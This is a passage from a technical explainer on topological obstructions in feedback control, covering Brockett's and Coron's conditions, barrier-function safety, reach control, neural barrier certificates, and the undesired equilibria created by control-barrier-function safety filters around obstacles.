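The obvious law u = −x, v = −y fails because it drives the robot straight to the origin, which sweeps no area and leaves the count unchanged. The robot has to make a detour to correct the count, and near the goal the detour is much larger than the error. Correcting an error of 0.02 takes a square path with side 0.1, and correcting an error of 0.0002 takes one with side 0.01.

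Brockett's condition also applies to controllers with a continuously changing internal state, as Jongeneel and Moulay note. Such a state adds a coordinate w whose rate the controller can choose freely, but the combined system still cannot produce the velocity with dz/dt = ε and all other entries zero. More generally, a system fails the condition if it has no drift, its velocity is linear in the controls, it has fewer controls than state variables, and the directions of the controls are linearly independent at the goal.

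### Wheels and thrusters

The standard model of a wheeled robot, the unicycle, has a position (x, y) and a heading θ. Its controls are the forward speed u and the turning rate v:

dx/dt = u cos θ, dy/dt = u sin θ, dθ/dt = v

Let the goal be (0, 0) with heading 0, facing along the x-axis. The robot can't slide sideways, so it can't produce the velocity (0, ε, 0) at this heading. It can produce this velocity at a heading of 90°, though, by driving forward slowly. In fact, the unicycle can produce every velocity at some heading, so it passes a careless version of the test that asks only whether each small velocity occurs somewhere.

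The proof requires more, because the state x* it finds lies inside M, and M can be as small as we like, so only headings near 0 count. For any heading strictly between −90° and 90°, cos θ is positive, so dx/dt = 0 only if u = 0, which makes dy/dt = 0 as well. The unicycle therefore fails the local test.

Kvalheim and Koditschek avoid the restriction on headings by replacing the constant vector e with a vector field that turns with the robot:

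X(x, y, θ) = ε (sin θ, −cos θ, 0)

This is a sideways slip to the robot's right, whatever its heading. To produce it, the robot would need u(cos θ, sin θ) to equal ε(sin θ, −cos θ), but these two vectors are perpendicular, so they can be equal only if both are zero.

Coron applies Brockett's condition to a spacecraft that turns by firing jets. With three independent torques, the spacecraft satisfies the condition, and a continuous law stabilizes any chosen attitude locally. With two, it can remain controllable, depending on its mass distribution and the torque axes, but it fails the condition. It fails because no combination of state and torques leaves the attitude unchanged while accelerating the spin about an axis outside the plane of the two available accelerations. If the attitude is not changing, the spin is zero and there are no gyroscopic effects, so the acceleration can only come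 from the jets and must lie in that plane.

### From points to sets

A designer may want the system to settle into a set of states rather than a single point. A walking robot, for instance, should settle into a repeating gait, which is a loop of states. Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition to any closed and bounded set A whose Euler characteristic is not zero. Suppose a continuous feedback law with unique trajectories makes A asymptotically stable. Then for every sufficiently small continuous vector field X near A, which they call an adversary, there is a state near A where the system can produce the velocity given by X.

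Their proof follows the same four steps with X in place of e. The set M now surrounds A and has the same Euler characteristic as A. If this number isn't zero, F − X must vanish somewhere in M. But the unicycle can't match X when X is the slip field, and the integrator can't match X = (0, 0, ε). This rules out points, line segments, disks, spheres and figure eights (characteristic −1) as stable sets for both systems.

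A circle has Euler characteristic 0, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and continuous laws can stabilize circles for both systems. If the unicycle only has to reach the point (0, 0) and may face any direction, its target is the circle of all headings at that point. One law that works turns the unicycle at a constant rate and sets its forward speed to u = −(x cos θ + y sin θ), so it drives forward when the goal is ahead and backward when the goal is behind. Its distance from the goal never increases, and because it keeps turning, the distance shrinks to zero and the unicycle ends up spinning in place.

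For the integrator, Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, discuss a law for a slightly modified system that they adapt from Mansouri. With r² = x² + y², the same law works on the integrator itself:

u = −yz − x(r² − 1), v = xz − y(r² − 1)

Substituting gives dr/dt = −r(r² − 1) and dz/dt = −r²z. From any starting point off the z-axis, the robot approaches the unit circle, moves around it while the count decays to zero, and comes to rest at a point that depends on where it started. Replacing the 1 with ρ² gives a circle of any smaller radius ρ, so the robot can end up as close to the goal as the designer likes. But the count then decays like e^(−ρ²t) on the circle, so under this law the decay takes a hundred times longer on a circle ten times smaller.

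### Counting turns

Producing every small velocity is not enough for stability. Consider this system in the plane, which has no controls at all:

dx/dt = x² − y², dy/dt = 2xy

If we read (x, y) as the complex number x + iy, the velocity is its square. Every complex number has a square root, so every small velocity occurs near the origin, and the system passes Brockett's condition. But the origin isn't stable, since a point slightly to its right on the x-axis moves away. The index rules out stability, because the velocity arrow makes two full turns along a loop around the origin, and stability requires exactly one. *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics* (2022) describes this as a field that twists too much.

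In 1990 Coron turned this observation into a test for systems with controls. Let Σ be the set of pairs (x, u) near (0, 0) that give a non-zero velocity. In the plane, any closed loop in Σ gives a closed loop of velocities, which winds around zero a whole number of times. If a continuous law k stabilizes the goal, then as x moves once around a small circle about the goal, the pairs (x, k(x)) form a loop in Σ with winding number 1. Coron's condition therefore requires that some loop in Σ, or some combination of loops, gives the number 1. The squaring system gives only even numbers, so it fails the condition.

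In n dimensions, closed surfaces of dimension n − 1 take the place of loops. Homology, the part of topology that counts how such surfaces enclose holes, gives the general form for n ≥ 2:

f∗(Hₙ₋₁(Σ)) = Hₙ₋₁(ℝⁿ∖{0})

The right-hand side of Coron's condition is a copy of the integers, which count how many times a surface of velocities wraps around zero. The left-hand side contains the counts that the system can produce. The condition requires the two sides to be equal, so the system must be able to produce every count.

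### How the tests rank

For a single goal point in ordinary space with unlimited controls, Brockett's test is strictly weaker than Kvalheim and Koditschek's, which is strictly weaker than Coron's. Kvalheim and Koditschek give the example dx/dt = x² − y², dy/dt = 4xy², which passes Brockett's test but fails theirs. For the adversary ε(1, −x) with ε > 0, the system would need a point where x² − y² = ε and 4xy² = −εx. The second equation forces x = 0, and the first then becomes −y² = ε, which is impossible. The squaring system passes their test because a rest point of index 2 doesn't disappear under a small change, but it fails Coron's. Finding an adversary is often easier than computing the homology that Coron's test requires.

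Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization*, extended the homology test to any closed and bounded set, including those with characteristic 0. If two smooth vector fields both make the same set A asymptotically stable, then near A but outside it, one can deform the first into the second without any arrow vanishing. One can therefore test a system by taking any field known to stabilize A and checking whether the system can produce arrows that turn in the same way.

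His example is a vehicle on a Möbius band that can move only back and forth along one line at each point. This line turns steadily as the vehicle goes round the band. No continuous law can bring the vehicle to the circle along the middle of the band. The obstruction appears on a path at a constant distance from that circle, which goes round the band twice before it closes. Along this path, the vehicle's possible directions of motion make two full turns relative to the band, while directions pointing straight at the middle make none. However, this test can't distinguish between two fields that run the same way round a closed orbit, even if one attracts nearby trajectories and the other repels them.

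Kvalheim's *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* (2023) compares the homology and adversary tests for general sets. If the available actions at each state form a vector space (a vector bundle), any system that passes the homology test also passes the adversary test. This result also requires a state space with a consistent orientation, which a Möbius band lacks, and a target set with non-zero characteristic. If the actions at each state can form a set of another shape (a fibre bundle), neither test implies the other.

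The order does not hold for a robot that must always move at speed 1 but can move in any direction. It passes the homology test because it can produce every direction, but it fails the adversary test because it has no velocities near zero.

Jongeneel and colleagues showed that this is less of a conflict than it seems. The robot can drive straight at its goal. It arrives after a time equal to its distance and stays there, if we interpret the jump in the law at the goal by averaging the velocities around it. The adversary test rules out laws that are continuous everywhere, including at the target, whereas the homology test also covers laws that jump at the target. For this wider class, Jongeneel and colleagues propose a different adversary test, which checks only whether the system can move in every direction near the target, regardless of speed. For targets with non-zero characteristic in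 ordinary space, the homology test implies this one. The integrator still fails because none of its velocities points straight along the z-axis, so allowing the law to jump only at the goal doesn't help.

All these conditions are necessary, and none is sufficient. Because a source in the plane also has index +1, the system dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y passes every one of them, although all its trajectories run away from the origin. Christopherson and Jafari (2026), in *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition*, recall an example of Coron's that does have a control:

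dx₁/dt = x₃²(x₁ − x₂), dx₂/dt = x₃²(x₂ − x₃), dx₃/dt = u

It satisfies his condition, but no continuous law stabilizes it. On the plane x₃ = 0, only x₃ can change. A stabilizing law allows no other rest points near the goal, so u can't be zero on this plane except at the origin. The plane without the origin is connected and u is continuous, so u has the same sign everywhere on it. If u is positive, no trajectory can cross the plane downward. A trajectory that starts above the plane with x₂ < 0 therefore keeps x₃ ≥ 0, so x₂ never increases and never returns to 0. If u is negative, the same argument works below the plane with x₂ > 0.

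### Missing directions and missing room

The point robot beside its pillar passes all these tests at every position, because its velocity equals its action. Its obstruction is global and appears only when the designer wants the basin of attraction to surround the pillar. The integrator moves in a space with no holes, but its missing directions of motion create a local obstruction, so no continuous law gives its goal even a tiny basin. Jongeneel and Moulay mention that Sontag calls these restrictions on motion "virtual obstacles".

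A third control that acts directly on z would remove the integrator's difficulty, just as a third jet makes a spacecraft's attitude locally stabilizable, but no extra motor would help the robot at the pillar. Coron also describes remedies that keep the same controls but let the feedback law be discontinuous or depend on time.

The local obstruction can also be fragile. Jongeneel and Moulay add a small term εx to the third equation of the integrator, so that dz/dt = εx + yu − xv. For any ε > 0, the linear approximation at the goal is then controllable, and a linear feedback law stabilizes the goal locally. But control over z is very weak when ε is small. To change z at a rate of 0.01 while standing still, with ε = 0.001, the robot has to stand 10 units away from the goal. They warn that such tests must be applied to numerically obtained models with great care, because a small modelling error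 can turn a fail into a pass. By contrast, a small error in the position of a free-standing pillar does not remove the hole it makes in the floor, so the obstruction caused by the hole remains.

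## When can no continuous controller keep a system inside its safe set?

The obstructions so far have all involved a goal, but one can also arise when the system only has to stay safe. Suppose a robot in a round room always moves at speed 1 but can choose any direction. From any starting position, it can stay in the room by driving in a small enough circle. But no continuous feedback law keeps it in the room from every starting position.

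### A safe system needs a place to rest

The reason, mentioned in the first section, is that a continuous vector field must be zero somewhere in a closed, bounded region C if the Euler characteristic of C is not zero and the field never points out of C at the edge. De Sa and Ames prove this in two steps for regions with a smooth edge.

When all the arrows at the edge point strictly inward, the existence of a zero follows directly from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem. If some arrows run along the edge, we can add Y/n to the original field for each positive integer n, where Y is a continuous field that points strictly inward everywhere on the edge. The sum also points strictly inward there, so it is zero at some point pₙ of C. Because C is closed and bounded, a subsequence of these points converges to a point p in C, and by continuity the original field is zero at p.

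So a continuous law that keeps a system in such a region has a rest point there. For a machine that can shut down safely, this could be the shut-down state. The robot with speed 1 never rests, and its room is a disk with characteristic 1, so no continuous law can keep it inside. The law "drive counter-clockwise around the centre of the room" is discontinuous only at the centre. If a pillar stands there, the floor is a ring with characteristic 0, and this law is continuous and safe. A second pillar lowers the characteristic to −1, so again no continuous law can keep the robot safe.

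### Staying inside with a margin

Many systems can stay safe by standing still. A unicycle with zero forward speed and zero turning rate never leaves a set it starts in, but if it stands at the edge, the slightest outward push takes it out. Kvalheim and Koditschek therefore study a stricter kind of safety, in which a trajectory that starts anywhere in the set, including its edge, is in the interior at every later time.

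The theorem concerns a bounded set S whose Euler characteristic is not zero. If a continuous feedback law with unique trajectories makes S strictly safe in this sense, then for every sufficiently small continuous vector field X, there is a state x in S where the system can produce the velocity X(x).

The proof reduces safety to stability. Under such a law, the set S moves into its own interior and keeps shrinking toward an asymptotically stable set with the same Euler characteristic as S. The theorem on stabilizing sets from the previous section then applies to this limiting set. The result holds even if the edge of S has corners. It also shows that no continuous law with unique trajectories can make a bounded set with infinitely many holes strictly safe, whatever the system.

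One example is a wheeled robot that films an experiment in the middle of a floor. Its camera has a viewing angle of 180°, so the robot must face within 90° of the experiment while staying between a minimum and a maximum distance from it. With no obstacles, a continuous control law can meet both requirements with a margin. The robot turns toward the experiment while driving forward if it is too far away and backward if it is too close.

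If there are n obstacles on the floor, the robot can still turn on the spot, which deforms every safe state into one where it faces the experiment directly. The safe set therefore has the same Euler characteristic as a ring with n holes, which is −n. This is nonzero even for one obstacle, and the sideways slip from the previous section is a field X that the robot cannot produce anywhere, so a single obstacle makes the task impossible for every continuous law with unique trajectories. Kvalheim and Koditschek extend the result to models with mass, such as an upright rolling disk with a driving torque and a steering torque.

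### Three versions of the barrier condition

De Sa and Ames derive similar conditions directly for barrier functions. They assume that the safe set C is closed and bounded with nonzero Euler characteristic, that the gradient of the barrier function h does not vanish on the boundary of C, and that the closed-loop system is continuous. They do not assume that trajectories are unique. Their argument follows the same pattern as the proof of Brockett's condition.

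1. Suppose a feedback law satisfies the barrier condition, and let F be the closed-loop vector field.
2. Choose a vector field Z such that F − Z still never points out of the safe set.
3. By the fact above, F − Z is zero at some state.
4. At that state, the system produces the velocity Z.

If the system cannot produce Z anywhere, then no such law exists. Which fields Z are allowed in step 2 depends on the version of the barrier condition:

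| Where the barrier condition holds | Fields Z to test | Where the system must produce Z |
|---|---|---|
| On the safe set, possibly with equality | Any field, large or small, that never points inward at the edge | Somewhere in the safe set |
| On a neighbourhood of the safe set, possibly with equality | Any sufficiently small field | Somewhere in the safe set or as near to it as we like |
| On the safe set, with strict inequality | Any sufficiently small field | Somewhere in the safe set |

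In the first version, F may be tangent to the boundary. Subtracting even a tiny inward vector could then make F point outward, so Z must not point inward there. In the third version, F points strictly inward at the boundary, and it still does after subtracting a small enough field.

The second version also leads to strictly inward arrows, but on a slightly larger set. The barrier condition forces h to increase just outside the safe set, so when De Sa and Ames inflate the set a little without changing its shape, F points strictly inward along the new edge. How small Z has to be depends on how much they inflate the set.

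These results all assume that a continuous safe law exists. A strict barrier function guarantees such a law for a control-affine system, whose velocity has the form f(x) + g(x)u, when actions are unlimited. Therefore, if there are arbitrarily small vector fields that such a system's velocity cannot match at any point in the safe set, then no strict barrier function exists for that set.

### A safe action everywhere, but no continuous choice

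De Sa and Ames apply the first version to the system dx/dt = x + u in the plane, with the unit disk as the safe set. The term x moves the state away from the centre at a speed equal to its distance r from the centre, and the controller adds a velocity u of length exactly 1 in any direction.

Let h(x) = 1 − ‖x‖². The best action points at the centre and gives dh/dt = 2r(1 − r), which is never negative in the disk. Every safe state therefore has a permitted action that keeps h from decreasing, so h is a barrier function. But the field Z(x) = x points outward at the edge, and the system cannot produce it, because x + u = x requires u = 0, which is not allowed. So no continuous law satisfies the barrier condition for this h or for any other function that describes the same disk.

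We can also show this directly. At the edge, the velocity must not point outward, so x·(x + u) ≤ 0. Since ‖x‖ = 1, this means x·u ≤ −1, and because u also has length 1, u must equal −x. So u makes one full turn as x goes once around the edge. If u is continuous and never zero, it makes the same number of turns on every smaller circle around the centre, because the number of turns is a whole number and cannot jump as the circle shrinks. But on a tiny circle around the centre, u is nearly constant and makes no turns, which is a contradiction.

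The law u = −x/‖x‖ keeps the system safe and is discontinuous only at the centre. The obstruction comes from the hole in the set of actions, because if the controller could also choose shorter actions, the continuous law u = −x would keep the system safe by holding it still wherever it started.

Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give an example where u can be any real number, but the velocity does not depend on it linearly:

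dx/dt = x·q, dy/dt = y·q, where q = ((u − 1)² − (x − 1))·((u + 1)² + (x − 2))

The safe set is the disk x² + y² ≤ 10, so q must not be positive at its edge. The permitted actions at the edge form an interval centred on −1 where x is less than 1, and an interval centred on 1 where x is greater than 2. In between, both intervals exist, but a gap separates them. As the state moves along the edge from left to right, the action u must change from the first interval to the second, so it must jump. No continuous safe law therefore exists, even though each edge state has an action that satisfies the condition strictly and the system has a rest point at the origin. Blending permitted actions, which works for control-affine systems, fails here because the average of two permitted actions can lie in the gap.

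### A satellite that turns about two axes

De Sa and Ames also consider a satellite whose controls are its turning rates about two perpendicular axes fixed in its body. At any attitude, no combination of these rates produces even a slow turn about the third axis. If a safe set of attitudes has nonzero Euler characteristic, the satellite therefore has no strict barrier function for that set. It also has no barrier function on a neighbourhood of the set that a continuous control law can satisfy.

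Suppose the satellite must stay within 30° of a target attitude. These attitudes form a solid ball, which has Euler characteristic 1. If the satellite is off by exactly 30° about the third axis, it is on the edge of the ball, and neither of its controls immediately changes the size of the error. A steady turn about any available axis then increases the error. The satellite can stay in the ball by not turning, but no continuous control law can give it a margin everywhere on the edge or bring it back from every attitude just outside.

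A continuous controller can work if only the direction of an antenna matters. Suppose the antenna points along the satellite's third axis and must stay within 30° of the direction to the Earth, while the satellite may take any angle about that axis. The safe set is a solid ring, the product of a disk and a circle, with Euler characteristic 0. The two available turns can swing the antenna in any direction, so a continuous law can turn it toward the Earth.

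Kvalheim and Koditschek consider a satellite with mass and two jets, whose state includes both its attitude and its spin. If a bounded set of these states has a nonzero Euler characteristic, no continuous control law with unique trajectories can make the set strictly safe.

### Where the tests are silent

When the Euler characteristic is zero, the theorems don't determine whether strict safety is possible, and it may be easy to achieve. For example, if a unicycle has to stay on a round floor but can face in any direction, its safe set is again a disk times a circle. The previous section gave a control law that brings a constantly turning unicycle to a point. With the centre of the floor as that point, the law keeps the unicycle strictly safe. The unicycle never stops turning, so the closed loop has no rest point. If the unicycle may use only headings within 90° of north, the safe set becomes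 a solid block with characteristic 1, and strict safety is impossible.

Kvalheim and Koditschek leave the general case of characteristic zero open. Kvalheim's later homology test covers some sets with characteristic zero, but it is about whether a control law can make a given set attractive, not whether it can keep a region safe.

The safe set also has to be bounded. On a half-plane, the robot with speed 1 can stay safe without a rest point by driving straight away from the edge forever. Mestres and Cortés found that boundedness also affects which functions are barrier functions. If a locally Lipschitz law keeps a closed, bounded set safe, then every smooth function that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside is a barrier function, provided its slope does not vanish at the edge. For an unbounded set, some of these functions may be barrier functions while others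 are not.

A non-strict barrier function can also fail to allow a continuous law because the required actions are too large. In the variant by Alyaseen and colleagues from the first section, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, the controls weaken with the square of the velocity:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂²u

The safe set is the unit disk, and 1 − x₁² − x₂² is a barrier function. On the boundary where x₂ > 0, safety requires u ≤ −x₁/x₂². Near the point (1, 0), u must therefore be at most about −100 when x₂ = 0.1 and about −10,000 when x₂ = 0.01. A continuous function on the closed disk is bounded, so no continuous control law can meet this requirement as x₂ approaches 0.

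However, a continuous controller that keeps the system safe can still exist when a particular filter is discontinuous. With ordinary controls, dx₂/dt = u, the filter that makes the smallest correction still jumps at (1, 0), as the first section described. But the continuous law u = −x₁ − x₂, a damped spring, keeps the object in the disk.

When the available actions are limited, even discontinuous control can fail. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) gives an example on the unit disk, with dx₁/dt = 0 and dx₂/dt = u inside it, where u can only be −1 or +1. At (1, 0), the system initially moves along the edge, so the barrier condition holds with equality. But to stay in the disk, the system would have to keep x₂ at zero, which requires u = 0. Since that action is unavailable, no control schedule, continuous or not, can keep the system inside.

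### Leaving through the right face

In the reach control problem, a system that starts anywhere in a simplex must leave it in finite time through one chosen face, without first leaving through another. A simplex is a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space, and the corresponding shape in higher dimensions. Engineers have used reach control for aircraft, underwater vehicles and models of genetic networks.

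A system at a rest point in the simplex never leaves it, so the closed loop must have no rest points there. Ornik and Broucke (2015), in *Some Results on an Affine Obstruction to Reach Control*, consider systems dx/dt = Ax + Bu + a. Such a system can rest only at states where the controls can cancel the drift Ax + a. At these states, its velocity is always a combination of the columns of B, and a continuous law must choose a nonzero velocity that does not point out through a forbidden face.

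Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the slanted side be the exit. Suppose the possible rest points form a segment from the left side to the bottom side, and at these points the system's single control lets it move only in the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To avoid leaving through the left or bottom side, the system must move in the direction (1, −1) at the left end of the segment and (−1, 1) at the bottom end. If its velocity is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere in between, and the system gets stuck there.

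A second control can remove this obstruction. In a tetrahedron with two independent controls, if the possible rest points form a segment, a suitable continuous choice always exists on the segment, because the velocity can turn from one direction to another without passing through zero. If the possible rest points instead form a triangle that cuts the three edges meeting at the corner opposite the exit face, the obstruction can return, because a suitable continuous choice then exists only if a single direction is acceptable at every point of the triangle.

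*A topological obstruction to reach control by continuous state feedback* (2015) gives a complete test for systems with two controls. *Characterization of a topological obstruction to reach control by continuous state feedback* (Ornik and Broucke, 2017) removes the restriction on the number of controls and reduces the problem to whether a continuous map from the boundary of a simplex to a sphere extends continuously to the interior. The example dx/dt = x + u raises the same kind of question, since u = −x maps the edge of the disk to the circle of allowed actions and cannot be extended continuously to the whole disk while staying in that circle.

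Broucke and Ganness (2012), in *Reach Control on Simplices by Piecewise Affine Feedback*, divide the simplex into smaller ones and use a separate affine law on each. This discontinuous feedback solves the cases where continuous feedback fails, as long as some open-loop control solves the problem from each initial state.

### What to check before training a neural barrier function

Finding a barrier function by hand is difficult, so engineers increasingly train neural networks to represent one. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train a policy together with a function that proves it safe or stable. These methods train on violations of the conditions the function must satisfy, so they can work without a separate reward. One application controls more than 1,000 agents, each with its own decentralized controller.

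*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification for systems without control inputs, such as a closed loop with a fixed policy. The barrier certificate is a neural network B that must be positive on unsafe states, at most zero on initial states, and strictly decreasing along the motion wherever it is zero. Earlier tools usually trained a network on sampled states, checked it, and retrained it if the check failed. This method instead computes the loss from bounds that hold for whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the system is safe.

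If no valid certificate B exists, the training loss can never reach zero. But a designer can't tell from a stalled loss whether the network is too small, the training too short, or the task impossible. Topology can sometimes show in advance that the task is impossible. A valid certificate requires the closed loop to point strictly into the region B ≤ 0 wherever B = 0. If this region is closed, bounded and away from the edge of the state space, and its Euler characteristic is not zero, it must contain a rest point. So if the closed loop has no rest points, no valid certificate can have a region of this kind.

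Before choosing a policy, the designer can compute the Euler characteristic of the proposed safe set and look for small velocity fields that the system can't produce. Sideways slip is such a field for a unicycle, so no strict barrier function exists for any closed, bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and a nonzero Euler characteristic. More data or a larger network won't help find one. Kvalheim and Koditschek present their theorems partly as a way to avoid such searches, and de Sa and Ames want to use theirs in the automated design of barrier functions. The designer can instead allow every heading, add an actuator, give up the strict margin, or use a discontinuous control law.

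These tests rule out particular shapes for the safe region, but a network can often learn a region with a different shape. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the region where the learned function is non-negative only has to lie within the designer's safe set. It may therefore have a hole, and Euler characteristic zero, even if the original set has neither. Because the topological conditions are necessary but not sufficient, a network that satisfies them still needs verification. General-purpose solvers can verify only small networks with few state variables, so the paper's method handles larger networks by replacing the nonlinear parts of the problem with linear upper and lower bounds.

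## Where does a continuous safety filter get stuck?

The filter from the first section has an explicit formula, so for a simple robot we can calculate exactly which starting points fail and how much the filter delays the robot from nearby ones. We use the same point robot and pillar, but with the goal at the origin and the pillar's centre at c = (3, 0). The control input is the robot's velocity, dx/dt = u, and the nominal controller is u = −x, which moves the robot straight toward the goal and slows it as it approaches. The pillar has radius 1, so h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − 1.

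### A rest point behind the pillar

The point of the pillar farthest from the goal is (4, 0). The nominal velocity there is (−4, 0), straight into the pillar. Since h = 0 and ∇h = (2, 0), the slack in the barrier condition is (2, 0)·(−4, 0) + α(0) = −8. The filter adds (8/4)·(2, 0) = (4, 0), which leaves a velocity of zero, so (4, 0) is an undesired equilibrium.

To see what happens nearby, let ρ be the robot's distance from the centre of the pillar and θ its angle around the pillar, measured from (4, 0). The filter changes the velocity only along ∇h, which points directly away from the centre. The sideways part of the nominal velocity, 3 sin θ, stays as it is. Hence

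dθ/dt = 3 sin θ / ρ

At the edge of the pillar, where ρ = 1, this becomes dθ/dt = 3 sin θ. The robot slides along the edge, away from (4, 0), until θ reaches about 109°. There the straight line to the goal is tangent to the pillar, so the filter stops intervening and the robot drives to the goal.

Near (4, 0), a small angle from the axis grows like e³ᵗ, while the gap between the robot and the pillar shrinks. The point is therefore a saddle that attracts robots along the axis and repels them sideways. Only robots that start on the ray extending right from (4, 0) end there. From every other start, the robot moves around to the goal's side of the pillar and reaches the goal, without ever getting farther from it along the way. The ray has zero area, so convergence to the goal is almost global.

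Robots that start close to the ray do arrive, but late. Integrating the sliding equation gives the time a robot at the edge needs to get from a small angle θ₀ to a quarter turn:

T = −(1/3) ln tan(θ₀/2)

| Starting angle (radians) | Time to a quarter turn |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 |
| 0.000001 | 4.8 |
| 0.000000000001 | 9.4 |

Without the pillar, the nominal controller would bring the robot from (4, 0) to within distance 1 of the goal in 1.4 time units. If the pillar's radius is one metre, a millionth of a radian is one micrometre along its edge, so a delay of 4.8 units requires a very unlikely starting position.

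### Why another barrier function does not help

Mestres and colleagues give a general condition for undesired equilibria. They assume a strict barrier function, a goal in the interior of the safe set, and a nominal controller k that would reach the goal from everywhere if there were no constraint. A state x is then an undesired equilibrium exactly when h(x) = 0 and some number δ < 0 satisfies

f(x) + g(x)k(x) = δ g(x) G(x)⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇h(x)

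Here G is the optional weighting of the controls, and the left-hand side is the nominal motion. Where the robot gets stuck, this motion points out of the safe set, directly against the filter's correction. At (4, 0) the equation becomes (−4, 0) = δ(2, 0), so δ = −2. The near side of the pillar, (2, 0), also solves the equation, but with δ = 1. The nominal velocity there already points away from the pillar, so the filter doesn't change it and the robot keeps moving.

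These undesired equilibria can only lie on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. Wherever the filter intervenes, it holds dh/dt at exactly −α(h). At an equilibrium dh/dt is zero, so α(h) and h are zero too. There can be many such equilibria. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which every point along a segment of a flat wall is an undesired equilibrium.

*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proved that choosing a different h for the same pillar can't remove the rest point. On the edge, every strict barrier function is zero, and its gradient is perpendicular to the edge and points into the safe set. At any point on the edge, the gradients of two such functions can therefore differ only in length. Since α(0) = 0, the barrier condition there is ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ 0, and the length of ∇h doesn't affect which actions satisfy it. The filter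 therefore picks the same action for both functions, and the motion along the edge is the same.

Changing the function α doesn't help either, because it affects how fast a robot approaches the edge near an undesired equilibrium but not whether the equilibrium is a saddle or stable. With a steeper α, the robot in the example reaches the pillar sooner and then slides just as slowly. Chen and colleagues extend the result on where these equilibria lie to several separate obstacles and to many other controllers that solve an optimisation problem with a barrier constraint. The designer can still change the nominal controller, the weighting, or the shape of the safe set.

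### Saddles and traps

Mestres and colleagues count the undesired equilibria around a single bounded, connected obstacle in the plane. If each one is either a saddle or stable, there are l saddles and l − 1 stable equilibria, for some whole number l ≥ 1. The proof cuts the plane outside the obstacle along the trajectories that lead into the saddles. The l cuts divide it into l regions, each with exactly one stable equilibrium. One of these equilibria is the goal, and the other l − 1 are undesired points where the system can get stuck.

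Topology therefore guarantees at least one saddle, in agreement with the general count of rest points, but it doesn't guarantee any traps. Any traps come from the nominal controller and the shape of the obstacle. This matters in practice because a whole region of starting points leads to a trap, whereas the starting points that lead to a saddle form a set with zero area.

A small change to the example creates a trap. Let the nominal controller be u = (−x₁, −6x₂), which corrects the second coordinate six times as fast as the first. Without the pillar, it still reaches the goal from everywhere. On the edge, the sliding motion becomes

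dθ/dt = sin θ (3 − 5 cos θ)

For small θ the bracket is about −2, so robots now slide back toward (4, 0), which has become stable. Two saddles appear where cos θ = 0.6, at (3.6, 0.8) and (3.6, −0.8), so l = 2. Every robot that starts within 53° of the ray, measured from the centre of the pillar, gets stuck at (4, 0).

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) first reported such traps in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They studied the controller of Ames and colleagues, which treats safety as a hard constraint and convergence as a soft one. The controller computes a small action that satisfies the barrier condition and, as far as possible, lowers a Lyapunov function V. In one simulation, a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of a round obstacle, came to rest against the obstacle instead of reaching the goal.

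Their condition for a trap compares curvatures at an undesired equilibrium, where the obstacle touches a level curve of V. The equilibrium is stable if the level curve bends more sharply than the obstacle. The same comparison works for the plain filter in the example, where both nominal controllers follow the steepest descent of a function V. For u = −x, the level curve through (4, 0) is a circle of radius 4. Its curvature is 1/4, less than the pillar's curvature of 1, so the equilibrium is a saddle. For u = (−x₁, −6x₂), the level curve is an ellipse with curvature 6/4 at that point, so the equilibrium is a trap. The threshold between saddle and trap is a factor of 4 in place of 6, which makes the two curvatures equal.

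As a remedy, Reis and colleagues let the program rotate V about the goal so that the slopes of V and h never line up near the obstacle. They prove that no rest points remain on the edge, and in their simulations the robots reached the goal. But the rotation is a continuously changing internal state, so the loop argument still applies. If the resulting controller is continuous and makes the goal stable, the robot must fail to reach it from some starting points.

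The shape of the obstacle can also create a trap. Mestres and colleagues consider a robot that heads straight for its goal and meets a peanut-shaped obstacle whose dent faces away from the goal. The robot gets stuck at the bottom of the dent. In another example, the obstacle is a cup that opens away from the goal, and the system has a single control input. Every linear nominal controller that stabilizes the goal leads to a trap at the same point inside the cup, although a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

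A robot can also get stuck at a corner, where the boundaries of several safe sets meet. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives conditions for undesired equilibria at these corners. If two pillars overlap, a point robot in the notch between them stops whenever its nominal velocity points between the directions straight into each pillar. Because this covers a range of directions, a small change in the nominal controller doesn't free the robot.

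Traps can appear even where topology allows a continuous controller to succeed from every start. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is the disk of radius √10 around (0, 2), and the goal is the origin. A robot that drives straight to the goal never leaves this disk. But under their nominal controller, u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂), the robot swings outward before it converges. With the filter added, the closed loop has a trap at (3, 3) and a saddle at about (3.16, 2.12).

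They show that a bounded safe set in the plane has as many saddles as traps. They state this for every bounded, connected safe set, but the set must also have no holes. For example, a round room of radius 5 around the goal, with the running example's pillar inside it, is bounded and connected, but the pillar makes a hole. In this room, the filter with u = −x has one saddle, at (4, 0), and no traps.

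A nominal controller that converges quickly can still produce a trap when the filter is added. Mestres and colleagues show this for a round obstacle and a linear system with as many independent controls as state variables. For any two negative eigenvalues, which set the rates of convergence without the filter, one linear controller with these eigenvalues produces a trap and another produces only a single saddle. A designer therefore has to check the filtered system, but can always find a linear nominal controller without traps in this setting. With only one control, a planar linear system and a round obstacle give exactly one undesired equilibrium, a saddle, provided that h is a strict barrier function.

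### Cycles and runaway trajectories

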